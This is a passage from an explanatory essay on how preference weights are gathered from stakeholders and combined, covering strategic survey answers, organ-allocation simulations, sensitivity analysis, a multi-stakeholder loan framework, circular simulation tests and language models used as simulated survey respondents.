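For a housing office, the assumption about distances is a bigger worry, because stakeholders may care about who gets the flat and not about the weights. If all three groups are honest, the proportional rule gives each attribute a weight of ⅓. B and C tie at 0.50, and B gets the flat because it has waited longer. If the landlord instead reports 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60, when its true weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the combined weights become 0.35, 0.325 and 0.325, and C wins by 0.50 to 0.49. The combined weights are now slightly further from the landlord's own, so the theorem still holds, but the landlord gets the household it wanted.

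### Interests in organ allocation

Anagnostides and colleagues argue that organ allocation gives stakeholders strong reasons to answer strategically in AHP exercises like the one for lungs. Transplant centres want to perform many transplants. A small rural centre would gain from sharing organs over longer distances, and urban centres would gain from shorter ones, so staff may answer in their centre's interest when asked how much distance should matter. Patients and families may overstate the importance of whichever attributes would help them get an organ.

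Stakeholders can also try to influence which attributes are on the list. Anagnostides and colleagues expect centres to argue for measuring survival over one year or five, whichever makes their own results look better. According to OPTN (2023), the rules for hearts had never included priority for past living donors, but the heart committee agreed to add it after the network's Living Donor Committee recommended it for every organ.

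This is an argument about incentives, and Anagnostides and colleagues offer no data on how rural and urban participants answered. Even the direction of the incentive is disputed. In the public comments that OPTN collected on the new lung weights, Thomas Kaleekal, a doctor at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, supported a higher weight on distance partly because long trips are hardest on smaller programmes with fewer resources. Okada (2026) points out in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* that regions with many donors relative to patients can lose from wider sharing, so a rural centre in such a region might also want organs to stay close.

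### Self-interest or sincere value

Anagnostides and colleagues also question the 13.9% weight for past living donors in the heart survey and suggest that it should be zero for a fixed group of patients. Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, gives results from what appears to be the same survey, with 702 responses and an overall weight of 14.1%. The difference probably comes from how the groups were combined.

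| Group | Responses | Past living donor | Very nearby candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and caregivers | 138 | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| General public | 66 | 14.9% | 3.0% |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 396 | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Organ procurement staff | 90 | 14.2% | 2.8% |
| Laboratory staff | 12 | 13.7% | 3.6% |

The heart committee had expected past donors to receive a somewhat lower weight. Its members thought the result might be due to the many patients and caregivers who responded, since they would want to encourage donation. The table doesn't support this explanation, because patients and caregivers gave past donors the same weight as hospital professionals did, and the general public gave them the highest weight.

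Simple self-interest is also an unlikely explanation. According to OPTN, only 13 past living donors were on the waiting list for a heart between April 1994 and July 2019, so hardly any respondents could expect to benefit. Supporters of living donors might still want the priority for hearts as a precedent for other organs. But the 14.1% weight may need less explanation than it seems to, because it is almost exactly a seventh, which is what each of the seven attributes would get from someone who considered them equally important.

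The figures for nearby candidates are low in every group. If many urban hospitals had pushed for organs to stay close, the professionals' average would probably be higher than 2.9%. However, Messick's figures do not separate urban from rural hospitals, so some staff may still have answered strategically.

A better test would compare people's answers with what they stand to gain. Researchers could simulate how many transplants each hospital would perform under different distance weights, then check whether its staff favoured the weights that would give it more transplants. They could also use real outcomes. OPTN plans to track lung transplants by the size of each centre and by how many other centres are within 250 nautical miles, which should show who gained from the 2026 change.

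A match would still not prove that anyone had misstated their views. A doctor at a remote hospital who has seen patients die waiting may sincerely believe that distance should count for little. The network could test for exaggeration by telling a random half of the participants that it will use the mean of their answers for a particular weight, and the rest that it will use the median. Sincere participants have no reason to answer differently under the two rules, whereas exaggerating helps a participant only under the mean. The network could test for self-interest by asking people about an organ that neither they nor their hospital has a stake in. An experiment whose simulated stakeholders always answer truthfully can't show either effect.

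### How much manipulation to expect

Participants may not see how to manipulate the result. They would need to know how the network combines the answers, roughly what others will say, and how a change in the weights would affect their own patients. The landlord's lie about the flat succeeded by overstating urgency, an attribute it cares little about, which few people would think to do. But exaggerating the importance of a favourite attribute is much easier, and it often works when the office averages the answers.

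A truthful rule can also fail because it is too complex. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't understand such a rule may distrust it and try to game it anyway. A housing office could explain a median to its applicants in a minute, but would find a moving-phantom rule much harder to explain.

A large sample limits how far one person can shift the result by misstating their weights. With seven attributes, an AHP participant can give one of them at most 60%, by scoring it 9 against each of the others and scoring every other pair 1. If the network averages everyone's weights equally, one of 702 participants who raises an attribute from 14% to 60% moves the average by less than 0.1 percentage points. One person has more influence in a small group if it counts as much as the larger ones. The overall weights in the heart survey match a simple average of the five groups'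 figures, so the same change by one of the 12 laboratory workers could move the result by about 0.8 points, 33 times as much as a hospital professional could.

Groups can also gain influence by recruiting participants. The Lung Transplant Foundation offered its supporters a letter template that took one minute to send, and nearly 350 people used it to comment on the new lung weights. These comments were not votes on weights, and there is no sign that they were insincere. But if 350 people joined an exercise the size of the heart survey and each gave the same attribute a weight of 60%, they could raise its average from 14% to 29%. Using the median would reduce their influence but not remove it, because a truthful rule does not stop a group from recruiting more participants.

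People affected by a decision may also be entitled to press their own interests. One patient who had been on the lung list for over three years wrote that the new weights would lower their position and asked the Board to restore the old ones. Such a request isn't dishonest. The utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem include people's preferences about their own lives, so someone who hid those preferences would distort the total.

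Anagnostides and colleagues treat such answers as a distortion because they assume that participants are meant to give impartial ethical judgements. The AHP question is which attribute should matter more when ranking candidates, and participants could reasonably take that to mean either what is fair to everyone or what is best for them. A truthful rule would not settle this, since it reveals which weights people want but not why. An organisation could ask respondents separately what would be best for them and what would be fair to everyone, though they may well give the same answer to both.

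A decision system could also protect stakeholders' interests without relying on the weights they state. Okada studies a model in which regions share organs on the condition that none ends up worse off than it would be alone. Sharing wastes fewer organs, so every region can gain, but treating all patients equally often takes too many organs from well-supplied regions to meet the condition. Okada's method adjusts patients' priorities until the allocation meets the condition or comes very close. Regions would then have less reason to fight over the distance weight, but a patient's chances would still depend partly on where they live.

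## Simulations that use weights taken from people

Researchers use simulations to estimate what would happen to patients if a system used weights from a survey. Even honest survey answers don't reveal this, and a transplant network can't try one set of weights after another on real people. The simulations replay past arrivals of patients and donors or generate artificial ones, then count who gets an organ. Researchers have run them with respondents' weights for kidneys and hearts. For lungs, the US network later adopted weights based partly on a public exercise, so its forecasts can be compared with what happened.

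### Weights for a kidney exchange

For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited online in 2016 and 2017, what a policy for allocating kidneys should consider. Each person named four attributes that should count and four that should not. The researchers kept the three most popular kinds: age (80 people said it should count and 10 said it should not), health-related behaviour such as drug use (53 and 5), and health problems unrelated to the kidneys (44 and 9). Having dependants came fourth, with 18 people in favour. Age led partly because the instructions mentioned it as an example.

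Another 289 people then chose between invented patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. These traits combine into eight profiles, and each person judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers pooled the answers and fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each profile.

| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Favourable features | Survey score | Alternative score |
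|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer | 2 | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 2 | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 2 | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 1 | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer | 1 | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 1 | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 0 | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of matching 20 times, with and without the scores. Pairs of patients and donors joined and left the exchange every day, and half of the proposed matches fell through, as many do in reality. The program used the scores only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. Both versions matched about 62% of pairs overall. Patients of every profile had roughly that chance of a match without the scores, but when the program used them, it matched patients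 with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Other pairs did about equally well under both versions. A 70-year-old who used to drink heavily would therefore lose out mainly if the pair's blood types were also hard to match. The respondents had chosen who should get a single kidney without seeing anyone's blood type, and nobody asked them whether they approved of this result. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange.

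Freedman and colleagues also repeated the simulation with the alternative scores in the table, which keep the order of the profiles but shrink the gaps between them to almost nothing. The results barely changed, either with these scores or with others that kept the same order. They conclude that the exact scores hardly matter as long as the order stays the same.

This finding depends on using the scores only to break ties. If two plans have the same number of transplants and differ in a single patient, the plan with the higher-ranked patient wins, however small the gap in scores. The size of the scores can matter only when plans differ in two or more patients. Suppose one plan includes a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, and another replaces them with two patients from the table's second row. The first plan wins by 1.00 to 0.47 under the survey scores, but the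 second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 under the alternative scores. Such cases evidently occurred too rarely in the simulation, or cancelled out too often, to change the overall rates.

If the program had instead maximised the total score, the two sets of scores would have led to very different policies. Under the survey scores, one transplant for a patient with the top profile would be worth more than four for patients in the second row, since 4 × 0.236 is 0.94. Under the alternative scores, the program would almost never give up a transplant to raise the total score.

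### A simulated policy for donor hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues gave the weights from their heart survey a much larger role, using them with historical records of patients and donors to train a complete allocation policy. For January to March 2019, they calculated which allocation would have had the highest total score under the respondents' average weights, given knowledge of the future. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge and tested it on the rest of the year.

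The table compares this policy with the current US rules, with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and with the best allocation possible in hindsight.

| Outcome | Current rules | Life years only | Trained policy | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival of those not transplanted | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
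| Transplanted within a year of listing | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Total utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best achievable total | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The trained policy did worse than the current rules only on distance. Compared with the life-years rule, it gained slightly fewer years of life and gave slightly fewer patients a transplant within a year, but it did better for both disadvantaged groups.

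The score of 0.95 measures how well the optimisation worked, because it is based on the same average utility that the researchers trained the policy to maximise. A policy trained on quite different weights could score just as well when measured by those weights. The researchers could have tested whether people endorse the policy by showing the 26 respondents its results next to those of the current rules, in the same format as the survey questions. Some might have objected to things that the six outcomes leave out, for instance that patients can't work out their own priority from a neural network the way they can from a points formula.

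The ratio also depends on where the scales start, because utilities have no natural zero. One-year survival is almost the same in all four columns but adds about 0.21 to every total, because its scale starts at 50%. If the scale started at 87% and each percentage point kept its value, the ratios of 0.66, 0.92 and 0.95 would become about 0.39, 0.86 and 0.90. A more informative measure is the share of the gap between the current rules and perfect hindsight that each policy closes, because it doesn't depend on the zero point. The trained policy closes 84% of the gap and the life-years rule closes 77%. Sending hearts where they add the most years of life therefore achieves most of the improvement without a survey.

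About nine tenths of the trained policy's advantage over the current rules comes from years of life gained, which are projected, not observed, so the advantage is only as reliable as those projections. The current rules' figure of 4.53 years is also just below the survey's range of 5 to 22 years, so the weights have to be applied slightly outside the range that respondents considered.

### When rough weights are good enough

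The life-years rule's strong performance fits an older argument that exact weights often matter less than people expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' later grades from several measurements. Sums with equal weights predicted outcomes better than expert judges did, and even sums with random weights often did so, as long as each weight had the right sign. Dawes argued that the skill lay in choosing what to measure.

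The argument works best when the attributes tend to rise and fall together. If two attributes vary equally across cases and are uncorrelated, totals using weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have a correlation of 0.93 with totals using equal weights. This rises to 0.97 when the attributes have a correlation of 0.5, and the choice of weights hardly matters. It falls to 0.50 when the attributes have a correlation of −0.9. Urgency and waiting time have a correlation of −0.96 among households A, B and C, which is why the choice of household depends so much on the weights. Conflicts of this kind are common when a system compares only serious contenders, because an option that is worse on everything has already been ruled out.

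Dawes was also writing about predictions, which can be checked against later events. A value weight, such as 0.7 for urgency, cannot be checked this way, so rough weights are "good enough" only if they would lead to much the same decisions as the weights people actually hold.

By that standard, equal weights would have done well in the kidney study. Counting each patient's favourable features would have put the eight profiles in the same order as the 289 respondents did, except for two three-way ties. The survey added only the order within those ties. The comparison of heart policies also holds under equal weights. With a sixth of the weight on each outcome, the trained policy scores 0.31, the life-years rule 0.29 and the current rules 0.25. A policy trained on equal weights might still make quite different decisions, but Zilberstein and colleagues do not report such a test.

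### How far a weight can move

*Sensitivity analysis* replaces such general arguments with a calculation for each case. The analyst raises or lowers one weight, adjusts the others in proportion so that they still add up to 1, and notes the values at which the choice changes.

Take the average weights of the three groups in the housing example, 0.40 for urgency, 0.33 for waiting time and 0.27 for fit, under which household A gets the flat. If urgency has a weight of u, waiting time and fit share the rest in a ratio of 5 to 4. Household A scores 0.2 on both of these, so its total is

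u + 0.2 × (1 − u) = 0.2 + 0.8u

and B's total is

0.2u + (1 − u) × (5/9 × 1.0 + 4/9 × 0.3) = 0.689 − 0.489u

A and B score equally when u, the weight on urgency, is 0.38. If that weight drops from 0.40 to below 0.38, the flat goes to B. The table gives the same calculation for each weight, and for the caseworkers' own weights, which also favour A.

| Weight that changes | Average: now | Average: choice changes | Caseworkers: now | Caseworkers: choice changes |
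|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.40 | Below 0.38, to B | 0.70 | Below 0.41, to B |
| Waiting time | 0.33 | Above 0.35, to B | 0.20 | Above 0.46, to B |
| Fit with the flat | 0.27 | Above 0.31, to C | 0.10 | Above 0.52, to C |

These margins are useful only when compared with the likely error in the weights. In the experiment on rents and commutes, changing how the analyst asked the trade-off questions moved the middle attribute's weight by 0.06. An error that large in the weight on urgency or waiting time could change the choice under the average weights, but not under the caseworkers' weights. An office using the average should therefore treat A's lead as close to a tie, while caseworkers acting alone could be confident in their choice without measuring their weights more precisely.

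A smaller weight can need more care than the largest one. The caseworkers give waiting time less than a third of the weight they give urgency, but a slightly smaller change in the weight for waiting time than in the weight for urgency is enough to give B the flat.

Changing one weight at a time can miss the combined effect of small errors in several weights. An analyst can instead consider all possible sets of weights. If every set is equally likely, B wins in 41% of cases, A in 35% and C in 23%, so someone who knows nothing about the stakeholders' priorities can't say much about who should get the flat.

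Applying the same method to the published results for the heart policies shows that the average weight on distance would have to rise from 0.04 to about 0.54 before the current rules beat the trained policy. The weight on life years would have to rise from 0.37 to about 0.77 before the life-years rule came first. The ranking of these three policies therefore doesn't depend on whether the 26 academics and their acquaintances had typical priorities. This analysis varies only the weights, so the ranking could still change if the simulated outcomes are wrong.

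### What the lung forecasts got right and wrong

In lung allocation, the simulated outcomes turned out to be a bigger problem than the weights. Valapour and colleagues simulated six sets of weights on patients and donors from 2018 and 2019. All six reduced deaths on the waiting list, by 36% to 47%, so the move to a composite score seemed to affect deaths far more than the choice of weights did. Distance depended more on the weights. The median trip from the donor's hospital was 195 nautical miles under the old rules and ranged from 236 to 353 under the new scores. The network chose the weights with the longest median trip.

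Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compare the year before the new score took effect in March 2023 with the year after. The table shows their results, and some from other official reports, beside the forecast for the weights the network adopted.

| Measure | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | Down 40% (435 to 260 over two years) | Down 29% (24 to 17 per 100 patient-years, including people removed as too sick) |
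| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | Down 10% (177 to 160) | Up 16% (281 to 327) |
| Median distance | 353 nautical miles | 353 nautical miles after six months |
| Lungs travelling 500 miles or more | Up from 14% to 37% | Up from under 15% to over half by 2024 |
| Transplants for blood type O | Rate up by about a fifth or more | Number down 7% in six months (646 to 601) |

The six-month figures come from HRSA's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy*. The 2024 figures for long trips come from the annual data report by OPTN/SRTR, the network and its scientific registry. The distance forecast was exactly right at first and then too low, though it uses nautical miles and the annual report may use ordinary miles.

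Deaths fell, as predicted, but the new score may not be the only cause. The simulation held the supply of donors constant, but the number of transplants actually rose. Hospitals used about 17% of the available lungs both before and after the change, so the extra transplants probably came from having more donors, which would reduce deaths under almost any rules. Valapour and colleagues had warned that simulation results can only be validly compared with those of other simulations. They had also predicted that survival after a transplant would hardly change. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) notes that the network's two-year monitoring found similar short-term survival before and after.

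The forecast for blood type O was wrong because the simulation let people with type O receive lungs from donors of any type, when they can only receive organs from type O donors. The network established this in July 2023, four months after the score took effect, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Outsiders would have had trouble finding the mistake earlier because the public version of the simulator was a black box, as Shin and colleagues complain. Shin's group has built a replacement whose parts other researchers can inspect and change.

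The network corrected the score in September 2023 by changing the rating scale for blood type. It left all the weights unchanged, including blood type's weight of 5 out of 100. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) gives the points before and after the change.

| Blood type | Points until September 2023 | Points afterwards |
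|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

On the old scale, blood type had a published weight of 5, but the largest difference it could make between two candidates was less than half a point. Anyone who had asked for that weight to help people with type O got less than a tenth of the effect they might have expected.

After the correction, the transplant rate for type O rose by 29%, adjusted for differences between patients, but it was still the lowest of the four blood types. Lyden and colleagues estimate that if the corrected points had applied from the start, people with type O would have received 58 more transplants in the first six and a half months. About five fewer people with type O would have died, but about five more with types A and B would have. The correction thus made access fairer without reducing total deaths. It also narrowed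 the gap in transplant rates between short and tall candidates, although the points for height stayed the same, because changing the points for one attribute in a composite score changes how much all the others matter.

The weights changed in 2026 because of problems with placing the organs. Alcorn, in *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP*, had predicted fewer deaths and more efficient placement, whereas Valapour and colleagues expected longer trips to make the system less efficient. In the first year under the new score, more hospitals received offers for each set of lungs. A rise in organs going to people out of turn also coincided with the new score, though that doesn't prove the score caused it. Because of this rise, the Board increased the weight on distance from 10 to 15. OPTN expects the change to shorten trips but says it will not completely solve the problem.

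In the original simulations, the same increase in weight cut the median trip from 353 to 283 nautical miles and raised deaths from 260 to 269, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. But those simulations contained the blood type mistake and used the old distance scale, so they are a poor guide to the new rules. RT Magazine describes a later study in the journal *CHEST*, in which researchers from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the 2026 change. The change affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates, and policies that emphasise distance disadvantaged patients who are difficult to match, including those with blood type O. The 2026 change may therefore have undone part of the help the network gave those patients in 2023.

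## Experiments with invented or machine-generated preferences

The kidney and heart simulations used weights that people had given, but researchers who propose a new way of combining stakeholders' preferences often write the preferences themselves or ask a language model to play the stakeholders. This saves months of recruiting and lets them try a design before anyone depends on it. How much the results show about stakeholders, rather than about the software, depends on where the preferences came from.

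### A loan decision with three parties

Vineis and colleagues designed a framework that covers every step from preferences to a decision. In one of their two tests, the system recommends granting a loan in full, granting a smaller amount or refusing it. The applicant then repays all, some or none of the money. The stakeholders are the bank, the applicant and a regulator.

Each party has a *reward function*, which gives every combination of applicant, action and outcome a number from 0 to 1 that serves as a utility. The bank's rewards are high when borrowers repay, the applicant's are high when the bank lends, and the regulator's reflect both financial stability and access to credit for vulnerable people. A random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) learns from examples to estimate each party's rewards for new applicants. Another random forest predicts how likely each outcome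 is. The system then calculates each party's *expected reward* from each action. Like an expected utility, this is the average of the rewards, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a full loan completely, a 30% chance of repaying it partly and a 20% chance of not repaying it at all. For a smaller loan, the chances are 70%, 20% and 10%. If the bank's rewards for these three outcomes on a full loan are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, its expected reward from that loan is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.48.

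| Party | Rewards, full loan | Rewards, smaller loan | Expected: full | Expected: smaller | Expected: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Applicant | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Regulator | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Sum | | | **1.98** | 1.74 | 0.70 |
| Lowest | | | 0.48 | **0.56** | 0 |

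A *compromise rule* turns the expected rewards into a decision. Vineis and colleagues include the sum, maximin, the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which all work as they did in the flat example. They also include *compromise programming*, which picks the action closest to an ideal point where every party gets its best result. The full loan falls short of that point by 0.08 for the bank and 0.03 for the regulator, and the smaller loan falls short by 0.35 for the applicant. Compromise programming therefore picks the full loan, and only maximin picks the smaller one.

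The decision depends heavily on the rewards. If the applicant's reward for every outcome of the smaller loan were 0.3 higher, that loan's total would rise to 2.04 and it would beat the full loan under the sum as well. Applicants should be the ones to judge how much worse a smaller loan is for someone who asked for a larger one.

### A score that depends on the competition

To choose a compromise rule, the framework runs every candidate strategy on past cases and measures the results by several metrics, such as accuracy, profit and equal treatment of different groups. On each metric it gives the worst strategy 0, the best 1 and the others values in between. The user supplies weights for the metrics, and the framework uses the strategy with the highest weighted sum, its *composite score*, for later decisions. Someone therefore has to choose weights twice, once for the parties' rewards and once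 for the metrics.

The strategies being compared set the ends of each scale, so adding a strategy can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the metrics have weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

| Strategy | Results on the two metrics | Score, P and Q only | Score, with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 and 0.5 | **0.550** | 0.550 |
| Q | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.450 | **0.939** |
| R | 0 and 0.6 | – | 0.225 |

When only P and Q are compared, P's lead of 0.1 on one metric spans the whole scale and counts for 0.55. R does so badly on that metric that including it widens the range to 0.9, which reduces P's lead to 0.55 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.06. Adding R therefore makes Q win, even though nobody would use R, much as household D changed who got the flat under range normalisation.

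Fixed scales would prevent this. If both metrics naturally run from 0 to 1, Q scores 0.755 and P scores 0.720 whether or not R is included. Vineis and colleagues already measure profit as a share of potential profit, so at least that metric has natural endpoints.

### What went into the tests and what came out

The loan test uses records from Lending Club, a US lending company. The other test uses data from the Infant Health and Development Program, an experiment on whether home visits improve young children's cognitive test scores. The parties in this test are a healthcare provider who watches costs, a policy maker who cares about equity and a parent who wants the child to do well. Jennifer Hill, who built this version of the dataset in 2011, kept the families' real characteristics but generated the test scores by formula, so that researchers could check estimated treatment effects against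 known values.

Vineis and colleagues wrote the rewards themselves, rather than collecting them from bankers, borrowers or parents. They chose values to represent typical attitudes and added uniform random noise, then averaged the results over four runs with different random seeds.

Strategies that only predicted outcomes or served a single party tended to be accurate, but they did worse on *demographic parity*, which measures whether different groups get loans at similar rates, and they recommended a narrower range of actions. The compromise rules did better across the metrics as a whole. More data or a stronger prediction model improved accuracy and profit for the predictive and single-party strategies but had little effect on how the compromise rules compared. The conflict between performance and fairness was sharper in a variant where the bank valued a loan only if it expected full repayment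 and the applicant wanted a loan regardless of repayment.

This result partly follows from how the researchers wrote the rewards. Their regulator values credit for vulnerable groups, and demographic parity measures something close to that, so a rule that considers the regulator's rewards has an advantage on this metric over one that ignores them. The rule could still lose if the other parties outweighed the regulator, so the test was worth running. But the test does not show that consulting real stakeholders would make lending fairer. If real parties cared less about vulnerable groups than these invented ones, a faithful compromise between them could be less fair than a system built only for accuracy.

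Random noise is also easier to average out than the mistakes people make. If the noise adds between −0.1 and 0.1 to each reward, the average error over 100 examples is typically below 0.01. By contrast, asking more people the same questions would not have removed the anchoring in the experiment on rents and commutes.

Vineis and colleagues call their experiments illustrative, present the formal framework as their main contribution and leave the problem of obtaining real preferences outside it. They list user studies and real deployments as future work. They still conclude that the experiments show better accountability and transparency, although the only user and interface in the paper are hypothetical. In an earlier workshop paper, *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei made the stronger claim that their framework's decisions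 consistently outperform those of purely predictive systems on multiple metrics.

The workshop paper assumed truthful answers and left strategic ones for later. The newer version adds a bound on the damage that false answers can do. If a coalition of parties can shift each of its expected rewards by at most δ, the composite score cannot fall below

S − δG − δ²β / (2τ²μ²) − κτ

S is the score of a smoothed version of the rule, which chooses with randomness τ, and G measures how steeply that score responds to the coalition's rewards. The margin μ keeps rewards away from 0 and 1, while β and κ depend on the compromise rule. With the best choice of τ, the last two deductions together are proportional to δ^(2/3), so halving the possible exaggeration reduces them by only 37%. Vineis and colleagues have not yet worked out β and κ for particular rules, so a designer cannot yet calculate a figure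 from the formula. The formula also takes the size of the lies as given, which a designer could learn only from real stakeholders.

### Circular tests

A test is *circular* if the researchers generate the data from the same assumptions as the method they are testing. Suppose a researcher invents a thousand caseworkers, gives each of them weights on urgency and waiting time, has them use a weighted sum to choose between two households at a time, and then fits a weighted sum to the choices. With enough choices, the fitted weights will predict almost all of them. This is a useful check on the fitting procedure, but it isn't evidence that real caseworkers think in weighted sums, because the researcher built that assumption into the data.

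Suppose instead that the caseworkers put any household with an urgency of 0.8 or more first, and otherwise choose whoever has waited longer. If urgency and waiting time are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, no weighted sum predicts more than 84% of these choices, and the one that reaches 84% gives urgency no weight. In 68% of pairs, both households are above the threshold or both are below it, so waiting time alone predicts the choice correctly. In the other 32%, it is right half the time. Putting some weight on urgency corrects a few of those mistakes but causes slightly more in the 68%.

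A system built on that formula would leave out the consideration these caseworkers put first. Its accuracy would still look respectable, since the weighted sums in the heart survey predicted real answers less well. The researcher with the thousand invented caseworkers would not find the problem, because those caseworkers all decide by weighted sums.

Using real data in one part of a simulation does not remove circularity in another. Sauer (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, notes that researchers commonly use real data to make simulations less simplistic, but do so in different ways and may not always understand the implications. In the test by Vineis and colleagues, real incomes and credit scores make the loan applicants more realistic, but not the regulator.

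Invented preferences are enough to check that the code runs and that a rule behaves as its formula implies. Because the researcher knows the true weights, they also allow an exact measurement of how errors in the answers affect the decision, which is impossible with real people. A design that fails with invented preferences is probably not worth trying with real stakeholders. For example, randomly chosen questions failed to recover even simulated users' weights accurately, and real respondents, who get tired and change their minds, are unlikely to make the task easier. Success with invented preferences is weaker evidence, because real stakeholders may not have preferences of the assumed form, may misreport them, or may refuse to accept the result.

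### Choosing favourable conditions

Researchers who control the data can also end up, without meaning to, with data that suit their method. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, demonstrated this on purpose. They made up a statistical prediction method that they did not expect to be better than existing ones, and registered a plan in advance to test it in 128 simulated settings. It performed almost identically to the standard method from which they had derived it. They then made it look like an improvement in three steps:

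1. They changed the simulated data so that few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. The new method now beat one of its competitors in some settings.
2. They dropped the standard method from the comparison, because the new one still hardly improved on it.
3. They reported only settings with little data relative to the number of variables, where the new method looked best.

Each step has a plausible excuse, such as the need to keep a journal article short. Pawel and colleagues list 20 questionable practices. One is to try different random seeds until the favoured method wins, which works best when there are few runs. There is no sign that Vineis and colleagues did this, but results from four runs depend heavily on chance. Dropping a competitor from an ordinary comparison only leaves out one result, but with the composite score Vineis and colleagues use, it can also change the order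 of the remaining methods. In the example above, dropping R reverses the order of P and Q.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for such effects in published work. They tested two methods for finding subtypes of cancer and two for analysing gene activity, each on the study design that the rival method's inventors had used. Three of the four did worse than in their original papers, mainly because of the different datasets. The inventors had had plenty of choice in designing the original studies. One of the cancer papers compared its method with three competitors on 34 datasets, the other with nine competitors on 10 datasets from the same archive. The two papers had only one competitor in common, and its settings differed between them. Nießl and colleagues do not attribute all of the drop in performance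 to bias, since a method's inventors may also know better how to use it or may have built it for a different kind of data.

One remedy is to have different people write the methods and the tests. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, propose shared collections of simulated data to which anyone can add a method or a new way of generating data. They built one for methods that correct for journals' preference for striking results. One newer method performed consistently well on two of the collection's four sets of simulated data but erratically on the other two. An inventor who had tested it only on the first two would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

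A similar collection for stakeholder preferences could include people who follow weighted sums, people who use thresholds, people whose weights drift, and real survey answers. It would make the comparisons fairer, but Bartoš and colleagues point out that simulations alone cannot establish how close the simulated data are to reality. Registering a plan in advance is also limited because, as Pawel and colleagues admit, a researcher can run the simulation before registering the plan.

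### Language models as respondents

Language models might avoid this circularity, because they have learned from text by millions of people and can give answers that the researcher did not write. In one of the most successful studies, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, matched the participants' answers 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. In another study, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, and its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. It did at least as well on experiments whose results were still unpublished, so it was not just repeating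 memorized results.

Estimating weights requires data on trade-offs between several attributes at once. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) studied these trade-offs with *conjoint experiments*, in which people choose between profiles, such as two immigrants or two political candidates, whose attributes vary at random. The analyst estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers a profile's chance of being chosen. Hung and colleagues used five language models to repeat six published studies, with 13 experimental setups on subjects including housing and climate agreements. For each human participant, they created an artificial one with the same demographic details and showed it the same pairs of profiles.

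| What the artificial participants had to match | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appears among the chosen profiles | Close in all 13 setups, for all five models |
| The direction of each attribute's effect | Right for about 70% of effects or more in most cases |
| The size of each effect | Often wrong |
| The combinations of attributes in the chosen profiles | Mixed, depending on the study and the model |
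| The choices of the individual person they copied | No model passed in any setup where the data allowed a test |

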